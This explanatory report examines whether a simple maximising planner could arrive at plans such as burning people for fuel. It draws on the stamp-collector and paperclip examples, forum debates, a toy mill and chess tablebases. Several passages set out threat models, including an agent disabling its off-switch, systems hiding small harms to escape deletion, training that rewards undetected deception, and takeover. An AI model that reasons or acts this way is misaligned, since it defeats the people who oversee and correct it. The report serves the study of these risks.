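# Would a simple optimiser find elaborate plans nobody designed, such as using people as fuel?

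## The maximiser and the plan in question

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, a maximiser is a system that considers a range of options and picks the one it predicts will score highest on its objective, the quantity it is set to increase. In the best-known examples, that quantity is something dull, such as the number of stamps or paperclips. The machine has no malice towards anyone, but it arrives at a long and appalling plan for making more paperclips, such as burning people to power its factories. This report calls that example the human-fuel plan.

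Some readers find this absurd and object that a machine told only to make paperclips would never come up with such a plan unless somebody had built it in. Others reply that a machine searching through a finite set of plans must reach this one sooner or later. The objection is common, but no standard paper sets it out. It appears mostly in discussion threads, worded differently each time and often under pseudonyms. The reply, however, has a worked example that both sides can inspect.

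### Hay's stamps and Bostrom's paperclips

The example comes from Nick Hay, a computer scientist, in an article called "The Stamp Collecting Device". The profile page Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* reproduces its design and its ending. A keen stamp collector who also dabbles in AI builds a machine to enlarge his collection, and it works in four steps:

1. The device runs for one year with a connection to the internet, over which it sends and receives packets (the small units of data that computers exchange).
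2. It holds an internal model of the universe. The model gives the likelihood of each state of the world, predicts which packets will come in, and simulates the effect of any packets the device sends out.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected.
4. The device outputs the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

Hay expects readers to object that infecting the internet for stamps seems stupid, and that the device would surely realise the collector had something else in mind or settle for 170,000 stamps. He replies that his description of the design is complete and includes no step where the device considers such questions: "It doesn't think at all." When the collector switches it on, "the world stops, filled with stamps."

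Nobody could build this device, because no computer could check every sequence of packets or hold the model that the second step requires. But it is useful because its design is complete, so readers can check whether the designer put the shocking plan in. The four steps contain a range of possible outputs, a predictor, a stamp counter and a comparison, and nothing about viruses or harming anyone.

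The stamp collector became widely known through a video that Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, presented on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing. An episode listing, TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), dates the eight-minute video to June 17, 2015. The channel returned to the example within six weeks, in a sequel that TheTVDB's *AI Self Improvement* (2020) introduces with the words "After the deadly stamp collector". By February 2017 Miles was looking for something more concrete than what TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020) calls his "Killer Stamp Collector".

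The paperclip maximiser comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The maximiser would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

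Bostrom gave no steps between the goal and the factories, but retellings have supplied them. *The "Resource Exhaustion" AI Problem*, a blog post by Miessler, turns the story into a numbered list of steps. The machine connects to every online system, takes over the manufacturing plants, and builds one robot army to put up more plants and another to make steel. It then builds a third to kill all humans because they waste resources that could go into paperclips. Later it builds spaceships to look for iron elsewhere. The human-fuel plan is a similar elaboration, and people object to it because it is so elaborate. They generally accept that a paperclip machine would seek more wire, but doubt that anything so single-minded would work through eight stages of conquest.

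### The terms, on a Saturday morning

The remaining terms are easier to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a woman has five errands to run on foot one morning and wants to get home as early as possible. Her objective is the number of minutes left before noon when she gets home.

A plan is a sequence of actions chosen for its predicted result, here an order for visiting the five places. The plan space is the set of all plans open to her, given the actions she can take and the number of steps she looks ahead. She can do five errands in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so her plan space contains 120 plans. None of them includes a taxi, because the only actions she can take are walks from one errand to the next.

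Her world model is whatever she uses to predict the results of an action. It might be a town map with walking times, opening hours and a rough idea of the queues. If a new footbridge is missing from the map, she will score every order as though the bridge did not exist, and she may choose the wrong one however carefully she compares them.

She could have a computer work out the finishing time for all 120 orders and keep the best. This is exhaustive search, which checks every plan in the plan space. Or she could try four or five promising orders by hand, using rules of thumb such as "go to the bank first, it closes early" and "don't cross the river twice". This is guided search, which checks only some plans and chooses them using rules of thumb, subgoals or learned guesses. Guided search is far quicker, and its advantage grows quickly with the number of errands, since ten errands already allow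 3,628,800 orders. But it can miss the best plan. Perhaps the best order does cross the river twice, because the post office is empty at nine and packed by ten. The exhaustive program will return that odd-looking route even though nobody wrote it in, but the woman will probably never consider it because it breaks her rule about the river.

### What "simple" might mean

The objection tends to rest on the idea that a simple machine with a simple job wouldn't come up with a plan like using people as fuel. "Simple" can mean that the goal is simple, that the mechanism is simple, or that the system has limited ability, and the objection is much better on some of these readings than on others.

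The objection that somebody would have to put such a plan in is strongest when "simple" means limited ability. Imagine a program that runs a paperclip factory by setting machine speeds and ordering wire, with weekly output as its objective. It is fully a maximiser, but it can only choose speeds and order quantities, it looks one week ahead, and its world model relates wire and speed to output. People appear in that model as shift hours, if at all. No combination of speeds and wire orders amounts to burning anybody, so the program would not reach the human-fuel plan however long it ran, unless somebody added something to it. Defenders of the paperclip story can accept this.

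The phrase "unless somebody built it in" makes it easy to confuse two cases. Somebody could build in the plan itself, or could build in a much wider range of actions and a much richer world model, from which a search might then assemble the plan. Somebody has designed the plan only in the first case.

Now suppose that "simple" describes the goal, in the sense that a few words are enough to state it. The objection is then much weaker, because we can infer very little about a system's ability from the brevity of its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with a thought experiment. If an alien credibly offered people a million dollars of new wealth for each paperclip, they would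 have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. They would ask how many paperclips a given course of action would yield, and search for one that yields a lot. A participant in the discussion thread *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* offers a similar case, in which players of a computer game earn real money for every paperclip they collect inside it, whether they invent them, craft them or take them by force from the game's characters.

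A goal can be short in English and still be hard to specify. Another participant in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, who writes as Dmytry, pointed out that a machine given a vague request for paperclips might put a single paperclip in a mirrored box and declare that it had made infinitely many. The machine might also tamper with its own counter. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) distinguishes a robot that chooses actions by the stamps its world model predicts will exist in the world from one that pursues a high reading on an internal counter. Building the first kind rather than the second may take a lot of work. But the difficulty is in specifying the goal, and once a system has it, nothing about the goal keeps the resulting plans short or mild.

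On this reading, the objection shows only that a short objective doesn't indicate where to look for good plans, and that a system that can't check every plan needs guidance from another source.

The mechanism that remains is simple in the sense that it has few working parts. Hay's device has four steps, and the machine in the opening comment of *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* is simpler still. It "looks at all actions in turn" and mechanically picks whichever leads to the most paperclips. Both machines are about as strong as any planner one could describe, because each has all the computing power and knowledge it needs. Mechanisms this simple have no room for a designer's secret scheme, but they also have nothing that would rule out a plan on moral grounds or stop them once they had achieved enough.

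On a real, finite computer, however, a mechanism that checks everything soon becomes feeble. A participant writing as Manfred suggested in the same thread that it might be better to drop the word "intelligence" and consider replacing a chess program that checks every option with one that uses heuristics that work well on average. The second program is more complicated but much stronger on the same hardware. So a defender of the story cannot just assume that a machine somebody might build would have the power of Hay's device. Wei Dai, another participant, added that nobody could yet safely assume that general-purpose optimisers, able to accept a wide range of objectives, are feasible. A forum post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, separates two easily confused claims: that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds, and that realistic training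 and competition would produce one. Hay's four steps support the first claim but have almost no bearing on the second.

### Four conditions

Even if a maximiser exists and has some real ability, four things must still be true before it acts on the plan to use people as fuel.

- The search reaches the plan. The system has to check it at some point, whether by checking everything or because some rule of thumb or learned guess brings it up.
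- The world model represents the plan. The model must contain the fact that bodies hold energy, some way of getting the energy out, and the links from there to factory output. A plan whose benefits the model cannot predict gets no credit for them.
- The plan ranks first. It has to beat every other plan the system considers, including all the duller ways of powering a factory. Producing some extra paperclips is not enough.
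- The system can carry the plan out. It needs the physical means, and it needs to get through all the stages without anyone stopping it.

Hay's design settles most of this by assumption. The device checks every sequence of packets, so its search is guaranteed to reach any plan that packets can set in motion. Its model of the universe lets it represent the plan, and its year online gives it the means to carry the plan out, at least if the plan works by sending data. The only open question about the human-fuel plan is whether some other sequence of packets would yield more stamps. For any system that somebody could build, search, representation and means are open questions too, which is why arguments that begin with the device so often seem to prove too much.

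The same compression happens in shorter versions of the story. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans, who doubts that a paperclip apocalypse is likely, summarises Bostrom's reasoning as the claim that if a method exists for making things into paperclips, a super-intelligent machine "will find it". The word "find" covers both reaching the plan and understanding what it would do, and the only support for either is the word "super-intelligent". Even if the claim is true, it doesn't establish that the method is the best one available.

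The plan needs all four conditions, so it is at most as likely as the least likely of them. If, for illustration, each condition had an even chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the plan would go ahead one time in sixteen. A long and specific story therefore deserves less confidence than any single step in it.

The objector cannot count all of that reduction as reassurance, though. If a system fails to reach the plan, represent it or carry it out, the system lacks an ability that a more capable successor might have. If the plan fails because another plan ranks higher, that other plan could be harmless or could leave the world as full of stamps as Hay's.

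## The case that a plain maximiser would not find such a plan

People who doubt that a plain maximiser would find the human-fuel plan have at least three reasons, and answering one does not answer the others. Some think a machine with a plain goal would lack the concepts the plan requires. Others object that real engineering optimisers search inside simulators and never act on the world. Still others expect training to eliminate any system that starts to develop such a plan.

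### The goal mentions neither people nor furnaces

An instruction to make as many paperclips as possible mentions only paperclips. To come up with a plan to burn people as fuel, a machine also needs information about body fat, furnaces, generators and how likely people are to fight back. No program has this information by default. So even if nobody wrote the plan, somebody had to supply the information behind every step, which is close to supplying the plan itself.

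The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a strong version of this argument in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He argued that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples, doesn't give a machine intent or any "wants". It also doesn't help the machine work out what its knowledge implies, or what would follow if that knowledge were false. He said a malevolent AI would need all of this and an understanding of human goals and motives. In a longer passage reproduced in *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (2014), he said it would also need hands or other tools good enough to outmanipulate people, and that developing everything on the list would most likely take centuries.

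The usual reply is that the concepts a plan uses have to be in the optimiser's world model but don't have to be in its goal. The woman with five errands may cross a bridge because it is on her map, even though her objective doesn't mention bridges. Nobody has to teach the model each link between these concepts separately, or with a plan in mind. If a company trains a model on chemistry textbooks to get better wire, the model also learns how much energy fat contains.

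Brooks described the machines of his day fairly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, praised him in its response, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), for dispelling myths about cutting-edge AI, and complained that such exchanges had become a referendum on how people felt about the word "AI". But what machines knew in 2014 is a poor guide to what they can know, since a present-day language model can explain how a power station works.

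The remaining argument concerns intent. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019) argued that AI never needed to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, answered with a toy example that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. It is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states with given probabilities and rewards. The agent's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off with probability *p*, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it does better by pressing whenever *p* is above zero. If pressing reduces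 its reward by *c*, it does better by pressing whenever *p* is greater than *c*. Pressing the button is an instrumental subgoal, which the agent pursues only because it helps with the objective, so the agent doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to do it.

Russell's example shows that the agent doesn't need a separate drive, but somebody still had to put the human and the button into its world model, which confirms that the means must appear there somewhere. The example also gives the agent very few options. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that Bostrom's general statement of the principle moves from the claim that certain subgoals would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. That inference needs a separate argument when there are thousands of ways to get coffee.

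A rich world model also makes the paperclip story less plausible. Dmytry, the participant in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* who suggested the mirrored box, observed that a machine must understand a good deal of language and human intent to act on a vague request for paperclips at all. It would then have to misunderstand the request in a very particular way, grasping that "paperclips" could mean converting the universe but not that the person wanted only as many as they could use, and none the size of a quark. Another participant, XiXiDu, compared the machine to a decorator who has no feeling for his clients and cares only about being a good decorator, but who would still do what the contract implied as well as what it stated.

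BlazeOrangeDeer replied that a decorator follows unstated wishes because he wants payment or a reputation, or thinks it right to, and that knowing the wishes wouldn't be enough to make him follow them. This is a good answer for a machine like Hay's, whose objective is a formula and which uses its knowledge of people only to predict what they will do. It is weaker for a system that gets its goal by interpreting an English sentence, because the system can use the same understanding to work out what to make and roughly when to stop. A designer can build either machine, but the human-fuel plan follows much more naturally from the formula.

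### Real optimisers work inside a simulator

Dmytry's main objection, in the same 2012 thread, was that the word "optimiser" brings a misleading picture to mind. A program can improve an aeroplane wing by running a huge number of trials in a fluid simulator. He thought people confuse the simulated wing with a real one, and so imagine a machine that could improve real things just as easily. But no machine can run that many trials on real wings, let alone on real factories and people. To do without those trials, it must build a model of the world, connect the symbols in the model to the things they stand for, search inside the model, and then build what it finds.

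For example, the simulator in *Optimizing a Wing Inside a Fluid Simulation* (2020) leaves out viscosity, the stickiness that makes real air form a slow-moving layer along the surface of a wing. This is a reasonable simplification, but it means that the program can only discover wings that fly well in air without viscosity. It also can't discover anything about passengers, however long it runs, because the equations don't include them.

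Dmytry was right that nobody could build a machine that tries out every action in the world, but the paperclip story doesn't depend on one. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a forum post by someone who expects powerful AI agents to plan, starts from Dmytry's observation. A capable system will probably search its own world model for effective actions before acting, as Hay's device does.

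The story does need a connection from the model back to the world. A participant in the 2012 thread, cousin_it, described how little that takes. A system with an accurate enough map can use it to check what each action would lead to, then pick one and output it, and that output changes the world. The wing program would have this connection too if a workshop automatically built whatever shape it printed.

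The model can also come from training. *Airfoils Automatically Optimized* describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks to predict the next state of a flow from the previous one. They trained one on the output of an aerodynamics program and used it to design a wing cross-section with less drag. This shows that engineers can search a learned model successfully. However, the networks learned from simulators that people had already written, which is much easier than learning a usable model of an economy by watching it.

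Dmytry also argued that programmers in practical AI work define a goal in terms of the machine's internal representations, such as a number in memory. A system that can change that number can fully meet its goal without doing anything in the outside world. Participants called this wireheading, after the idea of stimulating a brain's pleasure centres through a wire. Dmytry stressed that changing the number is the best solution to the goal the machine has, so the machine would not be cheating by its own standard.

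In answer, cousin_it described a machine in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The machine starts with a complete description of its world, including a copy of itself. It proves theorems about that description until it finds an action that leads to many paperclips, outputs that one action, and halts. Dmytry objected that the machine might launch a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, which would fly back and rewrite the definition of the machine's goal. cousin_it replied that the program is looking for a number that satisfies a certain equation, and a number that would later cause somebody to replace that equation doesn't satisfy the original. Vladimir_Nesov argued more generally that an accurate map depicts the paperclips and the machine's record of them as separate things, so a goal can refer to the paperclips themselves.

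Dmytry still objected that many different worlds, including some with no paperclips, would leave the machine's map in the same state. Eugine_Nier accepted the mathematics but noted that the machine has a perfect model from the start, takes no input from its surroundings, and searches extremely inefficiently. The machine's defenders proposed that it could build a second machine with sensors, which could build a third. Eugine_Nier thought each such fix made it much less certain that the process would end in a paperclip maximiser.

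The exchange shows that cousin_it is right on the logical point, because a system with an accurate enough model can aim to change the world rather than just its own counter. Nesov added that this holds if someone implements the agent carefully enough, and Dmytry's doubts are most convincing when applied to that condition. If a builder carelessly defines the goal as the value of a counter, the system will have no reason to use people as fuel for factories, though it might still have a reason to stop them from resetting the counter.

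Dmytry also conceded that somebody could connect a program that searches molecular simulations to an automated laboratory, add models of the human immune system and of how health authorities would respond, and so produce a plague. "That would be the AI that kills everyone," he wrote. He regarded this as terrorists using a tool, unlike a general machine that decides to maximise paperclips. But the program would still have found a deadly virus by searching inside a simulator, without anybody having to design it.

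The remaining objection is about likelihood. TheAncientGeek, another participant, argued that fear of paperclip machines is justified only if there is a reasonable chance that researchers would create one by accident. If such machines need an architecture that keeps the goal separate from the rest of the system, researchers could choose a different architecture. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly criticises writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that an unfriendly AI is theoretically possible to the claim that one is likely.

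A common response is that the argument for doom was never about existing software. A commenter on *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* gives the example of a hand-written opponent in a shooting game, which is technically an AI system, and says the argument concerns general systems that can reshape the world on their own initiative and do it better than people can. That clarification is fair, but it leaves open whether training would turn such systems into maximisers.

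### Training punishes the plan long before it pays

The blogger titotal argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a plain maximiser would not find such a plan. The argument concerns what titotal calls a "fanatical" AI, one that pursues a fixed goal to the utmost by any means available. At the outset, titotal assumes that AI will improve fairly slowly and that taking over the world is not trivially easy, but does not defend either assumption, for brevity.

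The argument begins with how training works. The possible settings of a network's parameters can be compared to positions in a landscape, where height is the score. To be sure of finding the highest peak, the global maximum, a trainer would have to check every setting, which is infeasible with billions of parameters. Training instead starts at a random position and moves uphill until no nearby position is higher. That peak is a local maximum, and there are probably higher ones. Trainers can add random jumps, large at first and then smaller, but these don't guarantee finding the global maximum either. How far they search is a compromise between a better score and the computation needed to reach it.

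The score also guides the system only during training. An apple picker trained on red apples may learn the policy "pick red things", where a policy is the learned rule that turns a system's observations into actions. In a field of green apples, it would still follow that rule and pick nothing. So a system trained to get a high score may not try to maximise that score after training.

This part of the argument is sound but proves less than it seems to. Training searches a landscape of parameter settings, whereas the human-fuel plan lies in a space of plans, which a trained system that plans searches for itself. Engineers train chess networks by the same uphill climbing and surely stop well short of the best possible network. Those networks still beat every human player when combined with a search over moves, so a system that reaches only a local maximum in training can be a formidable planner.

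To explain why training would steer away from fanatical planners, titotal compares two AIs. Fred is a fanatic with a fixed goal, and Charlie has variable goals and no interest in global maxima. Someone asks each of them which storefront colour will appeal most to customers. Charlie reads the literature for a few days, runs some experiments and recommends light green. Fred spends a year on simulations and returns an exact shade that is 2% more appealing. Almost any buyer would prefer Charlie. Charlie can also work full time on running a paperclip factory, whereas Fred would have to spend some of that time plotting against humanity.

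Then the developers announce an upgrade from version 1.3, which makes red paint, to version 2.0, which will make blue. Charlie doesn't mind. The upgrade would end Fred's hope of a universe full of red paint, so he rebels, however poor his chances, and will probably be caught.

The storefront example is unfair to Fred. If his objective took account of what he loses by waiting, he would stop at about the same time as Charlie, and a maximiser can have such an objective. The upgrade is a better test because it forces a fixed-goal system to choose between exposing itself and losing its goal.

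The most original part of the argument is what titotal calls the "deletion valley". A factory AI trying new ways to make red paint cuts off a security guard's arm and registers a gain in red liquid. It does the same to several of his colleagues. Its owners then tear it off the wall and delete it, so the strategy's eventual reward is zero. The more people such a system harms, the more likely somebody is to notice, and a system that kills thousands also ruins its developers. The reward becomes enormous only at the far side of the valley, where the system has killed everyone and nobody is left to switch it off.

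Some invented figures show how the valley works. Suppose an honest factory AI makes one unit of paint a day for 1,000 days. A harmful trick would add 10% to daily output but carry a 1% chance each day that the owners discover it and shut the system down. With the trick, the system would last about 100 days on average and make about 110 units, far fewer than the 1,000 it would make honestly. If the trick were hidden well enough to cut the daily risk to 0.01%, the system would last about 952 of the 1,000 days on average and make about 1,047 units, more than it would make honestly.

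Titotal also accepts that there is a lower peak on the near side of the valley, "mount nefarious", where a system does small harms that go unnoticed. Titotal thinks it is almost impossible to keep a system off this peak when it evolves by trial and error, and suggests that recommendation software that radicalised viewers to increase their watch time may already be an example. On this account, selection would prevent open slaughter but not harms that look like accidents.

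The valley is also much better at stopping systems that learn by trial and error than systems that predict. Suppose a takeover has one chance in a thousand of succeeding and would yield ten million units of paint. If a line of systems learns only from experience, its members will almost always be deleted before any of them succeeds. A maximiser that compares expected output can calculate, without any earlier attempt, that the takeover is worth 10,000 units, ten times the value of honest work. Dmytry's observation that optimisers search inside a model counts against titotal here, because a planner can cross the valley in its model without anyone noticing.

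Titotal admits that a single-minded planner could easily arrive at a plan to kill everyone, but expects selection to prevent such planners from developing. The process resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, since people keep the obedient systems and delete the rest. Until a system is able to defeat humanity, it does better by allowing itself to be switched off. A rule against killing more than some number of people is also simpler than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion, so training is more likely to produce the simpler rule.

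Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, questioned on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether punishment would teach that lesson. She imagined a model that cheats on a programming task by copying the tests into its code, and on the same day falsifies some financial records. The developners notice only the cheating and penalise it. The model stops cheating on tests, but it was also rewarded for falsifying the records. It may learn some general aversion to deception, but also a preference for the kinds that people fail to catch. She considers the balance between the two an open question, on which people's intuitions differ.

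### Slow progress and difficult takeover

Titotal assumes slow progress because the breeding needs many generations of systems that can do noticeable harm but can't win. A jump from being able to kill one person to being able to conquer the world would leave no time for it. Titotal thinks such a jump is very unlikely because all intelligences make mistakes and take time to correct them. But slow progress helps only if the systems in between attempt harm and fail. A system that could foresee its defeat would behave well throughout that period, so its developers would have nothing to punish and could not easily distinguish it from a system that had become harmless.

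The difficulty of takeover has had more discussion. The World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind* (2015) argues that people will always use improved AI to improve themselves, so a hostile machine would have to outwit humans together with their loyal AI tools. Stuart Armstrong began the discussion *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, where he set out an argument that most advanced AIs would kill us by default. Its first assumption was that they could do so with very few resources and very little risk. jacob_cannell objected that this assumes a lot, because humanity becomes harder to kill as its own AI improves. Will_Newsome called it the assumption with the most solid arguments against it, and Armstrong agreed that it was a big one.

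This supports titotal's argument for early systems. Its weak point is the assumption that the defenders' tools are loyal. If those tools came from the same training as the attacker, they may also have learned to conceal small harms, and people would discover this when they were relying on the tools for defence.

Breeding AI for docility also requires people who want it to be docile. Titotal describes a dictator who rewards a military AI for ever larger massacres, a chief executive who looks away while his company's AI hacks competitors, and a well-meaning employee who deliberately has a fixed-goal maximiser built to prevent unsafe AI. In each case people reward the behaviour that the valley was supposed to eliminate. If AI systems could survive and copy themselves without human help, nobody would be breeding them. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares giving an AI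 an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, which may work for a while until a slight disturbance tips it over. Under those conditions, it would be hard to preserve either a devotion to paperclips or a willingness to be switched off.

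## The case that search reaches such a plan without being told

cousin_it, the participant who answered Dmytry with the Game of Life, came up with the machine that looks at all actions in turn. The idea came out of several conversations with people who thought a smart machine would surely tell right from wrong. cousin_it asked them to forget the word "intelligence" and picture this mechanical procedure. With enough computing power and enough knowledge of the outside world, it might find a way to turn the whole world into a paperclip factory. Some objected that such a machine wouldn't be truly intelligent. cousin_it answered that it would be just as dangerous however the word was defined.

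A procedure is easier to reason about than a mind, and the argument fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system chooses from a finite set of actions, A, and looks ahead a fixed number of steps, T. If |A| is the number of actions in the set, its plan space contains |A|^T plans, which is |A| multiplied by itself T times.
2. The system's world model gives each plan a predicted number of paperclips.
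3. The system checks every plan and outputs the one with the highest predicted number.
4. Therefore the system outputs the plan that its world model rates best, or one of them if several tie.

The conclusion follows because any finite list of numbers has a largest one. None of the premises requires the plan to be short or sensible, or requires anyone to have thought of it before. If the plan to use people as fuel is in the plan space and the model gives it the highest number, the system will output it.

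Another participant in the thread complained that cousin_it was assuming the conclusion by asserting that humanity could someday build such a machine. The complaint is fair, because the premises only establish what the machine would do if somebody built it. But that is enough to answer the claim that a plain maximiser could never find the plan unless somebody had put it there.

### Why the machine needs no taste for burning people

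Soares's parable about the stamp collector illustrates the third premise. Some naive philosophers study a robot that always makes the choice leading to the most stamps in its inventory. They decide that it must really be pursuing a quality of its own actions, which they call "stampyness". Whenever the robot surprises them, they conclude that its choice must have had a great deal of stampyness. They explain its refusal of an offer to set its internal stamp counter to the maximum in this way.

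Soares answers that the program gives actions no value apart from their results, because it only compares how many stamps it predicts each action will produce.

An exhaustive search evaluates burning people because burning is one of the available actions, and selects it if it has the highest predicted total. People who find the human-fuel plan absurd often assume, mistakenly, that a machine would need cruelty or perverse ingenuity to consider it.

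One reader of the parable objected that people value some actions, such as dancing, for their own sake. A designer can similarly attach a penalty to an action regardless of its results, but the designer has to put that penalty in. An exhaustive search has no reluctance to burn people unless somebody builds it in, so it doesn't need the built-in willingness that sceptics say it would.

### A mill with three workers

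A small example makes it possible to check every plan. A paperclip mill has three workers and two units of fuel, and it runs for five steps. At each step it can do one of three things:

- make clips, which uses one unit of fuel and yields one clip for each worker;
- burn a worker, which removes one worker and adds two units of fuel;
- idle, which changes nothing.

If the mill tries to make clips without fuel, or to burn a worker when none remain, the step is wasted. The objective is the total number of clips after five steps. With three actions and five steps, the plan space contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 plans, which a computer can check in an instant. The best of them goes like this:

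| Step | Action | Clips made | Workers left | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Make | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Burn | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Make | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Make | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The best plan makes ten clips by using all three workers until the fuel runs out and only then burning one. Without burning anybody, the mill can make only two batches before the fuel runs out, for at most six clips. Burning a worker at the start would leave two workers to make four batches, for a total of eight. Burning one after the first batch would give nine. The program contains nothing about scheduling. It found this careful-looking schedule by adding up the clips for 243 plans and keeping the largest total.

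The program isn't biased towards burning workers either. Of the 243 plans, 211 include at least one attempt to burn a worker, and 194 of those make no more than six clips, the most possible without burning anyone. The other 17 are the only plans that make more than six, and they all burn at least one worker.

### "Elaborate" costs nothing extra

The human-fuel plan sounds elaborate, and elaborate plans are usually harder for a person to think of than plain ones. Somebody running the mill would start with the obvious plan of making clips until the fuel ran out, and would need a horrible leap of imagination to go further.

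An exhaustive search has no obvious plan to start from, and it does the same amount of work to score each plan. The program applies the mill's rules five times to score five steps of idling, and five times to score the plan that burns a worker. If it lists the actions in the order make, burn, idle and counts through the combinations like the digits of a milometer, the winning plan is the tenth one it checks. If it lists them alphabetically, the winning plan is the 225th. "Elaborate" describes how much the result surprises an observer.

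Scoring whole plans also gets the program past the third step, which produces no clips and permanently reduces the workforce. A system that chose whichever action produced the most clips at each step would make clips twice and run out of fuel, after which no next action would produce any. The exhaustive program compares only final totals, so it can choose a step that produces nothing itself but leads to more clips later. Titotal's deletion valley is a similar obstacle.

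### Changing the mill

Small changes to the rules show how much of the result came from the search and how much from the person who wrote the rules.

| Version of the mill | Plans | One of the best plans | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 243 | make, make, burn, make, make | 10 |
| No burning | 32 | make, make, idle, idle, idle | 6 |
| Coal for sale | 1,024 | make, make, buy, make, make | 12 |
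| Three steps | 27 | make, make, idle | 6 |
| Eight steps | 6,561 | make, make, burn, make, make, burn, make, make | 12 |

When the programmer deletes the burning action, the search no longer finds the plan. The search is still complete, and the model still contains workers and fuel, but no combination of making and idling burns anyone. The sceptics are right that somebody has to give the machine an action that could carry out the plan.

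A further objection is that "burn a worker" was in the list of actions, with its exact yield, so the mill's programmer came very close to writing the plan. That is true of this toy example. But suppose the programmer had instead written "put an object in the furnace" and a general rule for how much heat each object gives off, and the objects in the mill included crates, pallets and people. The programmer would have had no thought of harming anybody, and the search would have had to find the plan to burn people. The more general the available actions are, the less the programmer needs to have imagined the plan.

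Adding coal stops the program from choosing to burn a worker. If the mill can use a step to buy two units of fuel, it can make clips four times with all three workers, for a total of 12. Three orders of buying and making reach that total. The burning plan is still available and still yields ten clips, but it now ranks fourth, so the program doesn't output it. The program gives the workers' welfare no more weight than before. It chooses coal because that yields more clips, and if the coal ran out, it would choose the burning plan again.

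The number of steps also matters. With three steps, burning never raises the total, but five of the 27 plans tie at six clips, and one of those makes clips twice and then burns a worker in the last step for no benefit. Because the objective counts only clips, that plan scores the same as the one that ends by idling, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines whether the worker lives. With eight steps, the best plan burns two of the three workers, one after another.

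To prevent this without deleting the action, a designer could subtract clips from the score for each worker lost. In the original mill, the deduction would have to be more than four, because burning gains four clips over the best harmless plan. A deduction of three would look like a sincere attempt to protect the workers, but the burning plan would still win by seven to six.

### Chess endings that nobody can explain

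The mill is small enough for a patient reader to check by hand, and its best plan is easy to understand afterwards. A real example comes from chess, where complete search has produced plans far longer than any a person would devise. An endgame tablebase is a database that records, for every position with a given set of pieces, who wins with perfect play and how quickly.

Programmers build an endgame table by working backwards. The program lists all the positions and marks those in which Black is already checkmated. Then it marks the positions from which White can give checkmate on the next move, then those in which every move Black can make leads to one of these, and so on until it can mark no more. Because the program handles each position once, it doesn't have to play out every possible game separately, but it gets the same results. Nobody tells it that a queen is worth more than a knight,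 or that it helps to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Guy Haworth, who studies endgames at the University of Reading, defines the chess endgame in *Chess endgame news* (2013) as the set of positions that data and algorithms can settle without any chess insight.

In 2012, the seven-piece Lomonosov tablebases, which took up about 140 terabytes, revealed a forced checkmate in 549 moves, or 1,097 counting each side's turns separately (ChessBase, *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, 2022). White has a king, queen and pawn against a king, rook, bishop and knight, and wins however well Black defends.

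In the line Haworth describes, White promotes the pawn to a knight on the sixth move, although players nearly always choose a queen. Neither side then captures anything until move 509, when White gives up the new knight for Black's rook. White wins Black's knight on move 539 and gives checkmate ten moves later. On 13.2% of White's turns, or roughly 72 of them, only one move keeps the win. On a further 72.9%, other moves would still win but only one is the quickest. White therefore has little freedom if it is to win as quickly as possible, and a player who understood the general idea but chose wrongly on any of those 72 turns would throw away the win.

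Haworth also had an ordinary chess program, Fritz 10, play from this position. It could consult tables for smaller endings and searched 14 individual moves ahead. It survived long enough to earn a draw under the rule that allows one after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. It then lost a knight on move 53 and was checkmated on move 66. Perfect defence would have lasted until move 549, so a good guided search fell far short of what the complete search had found.

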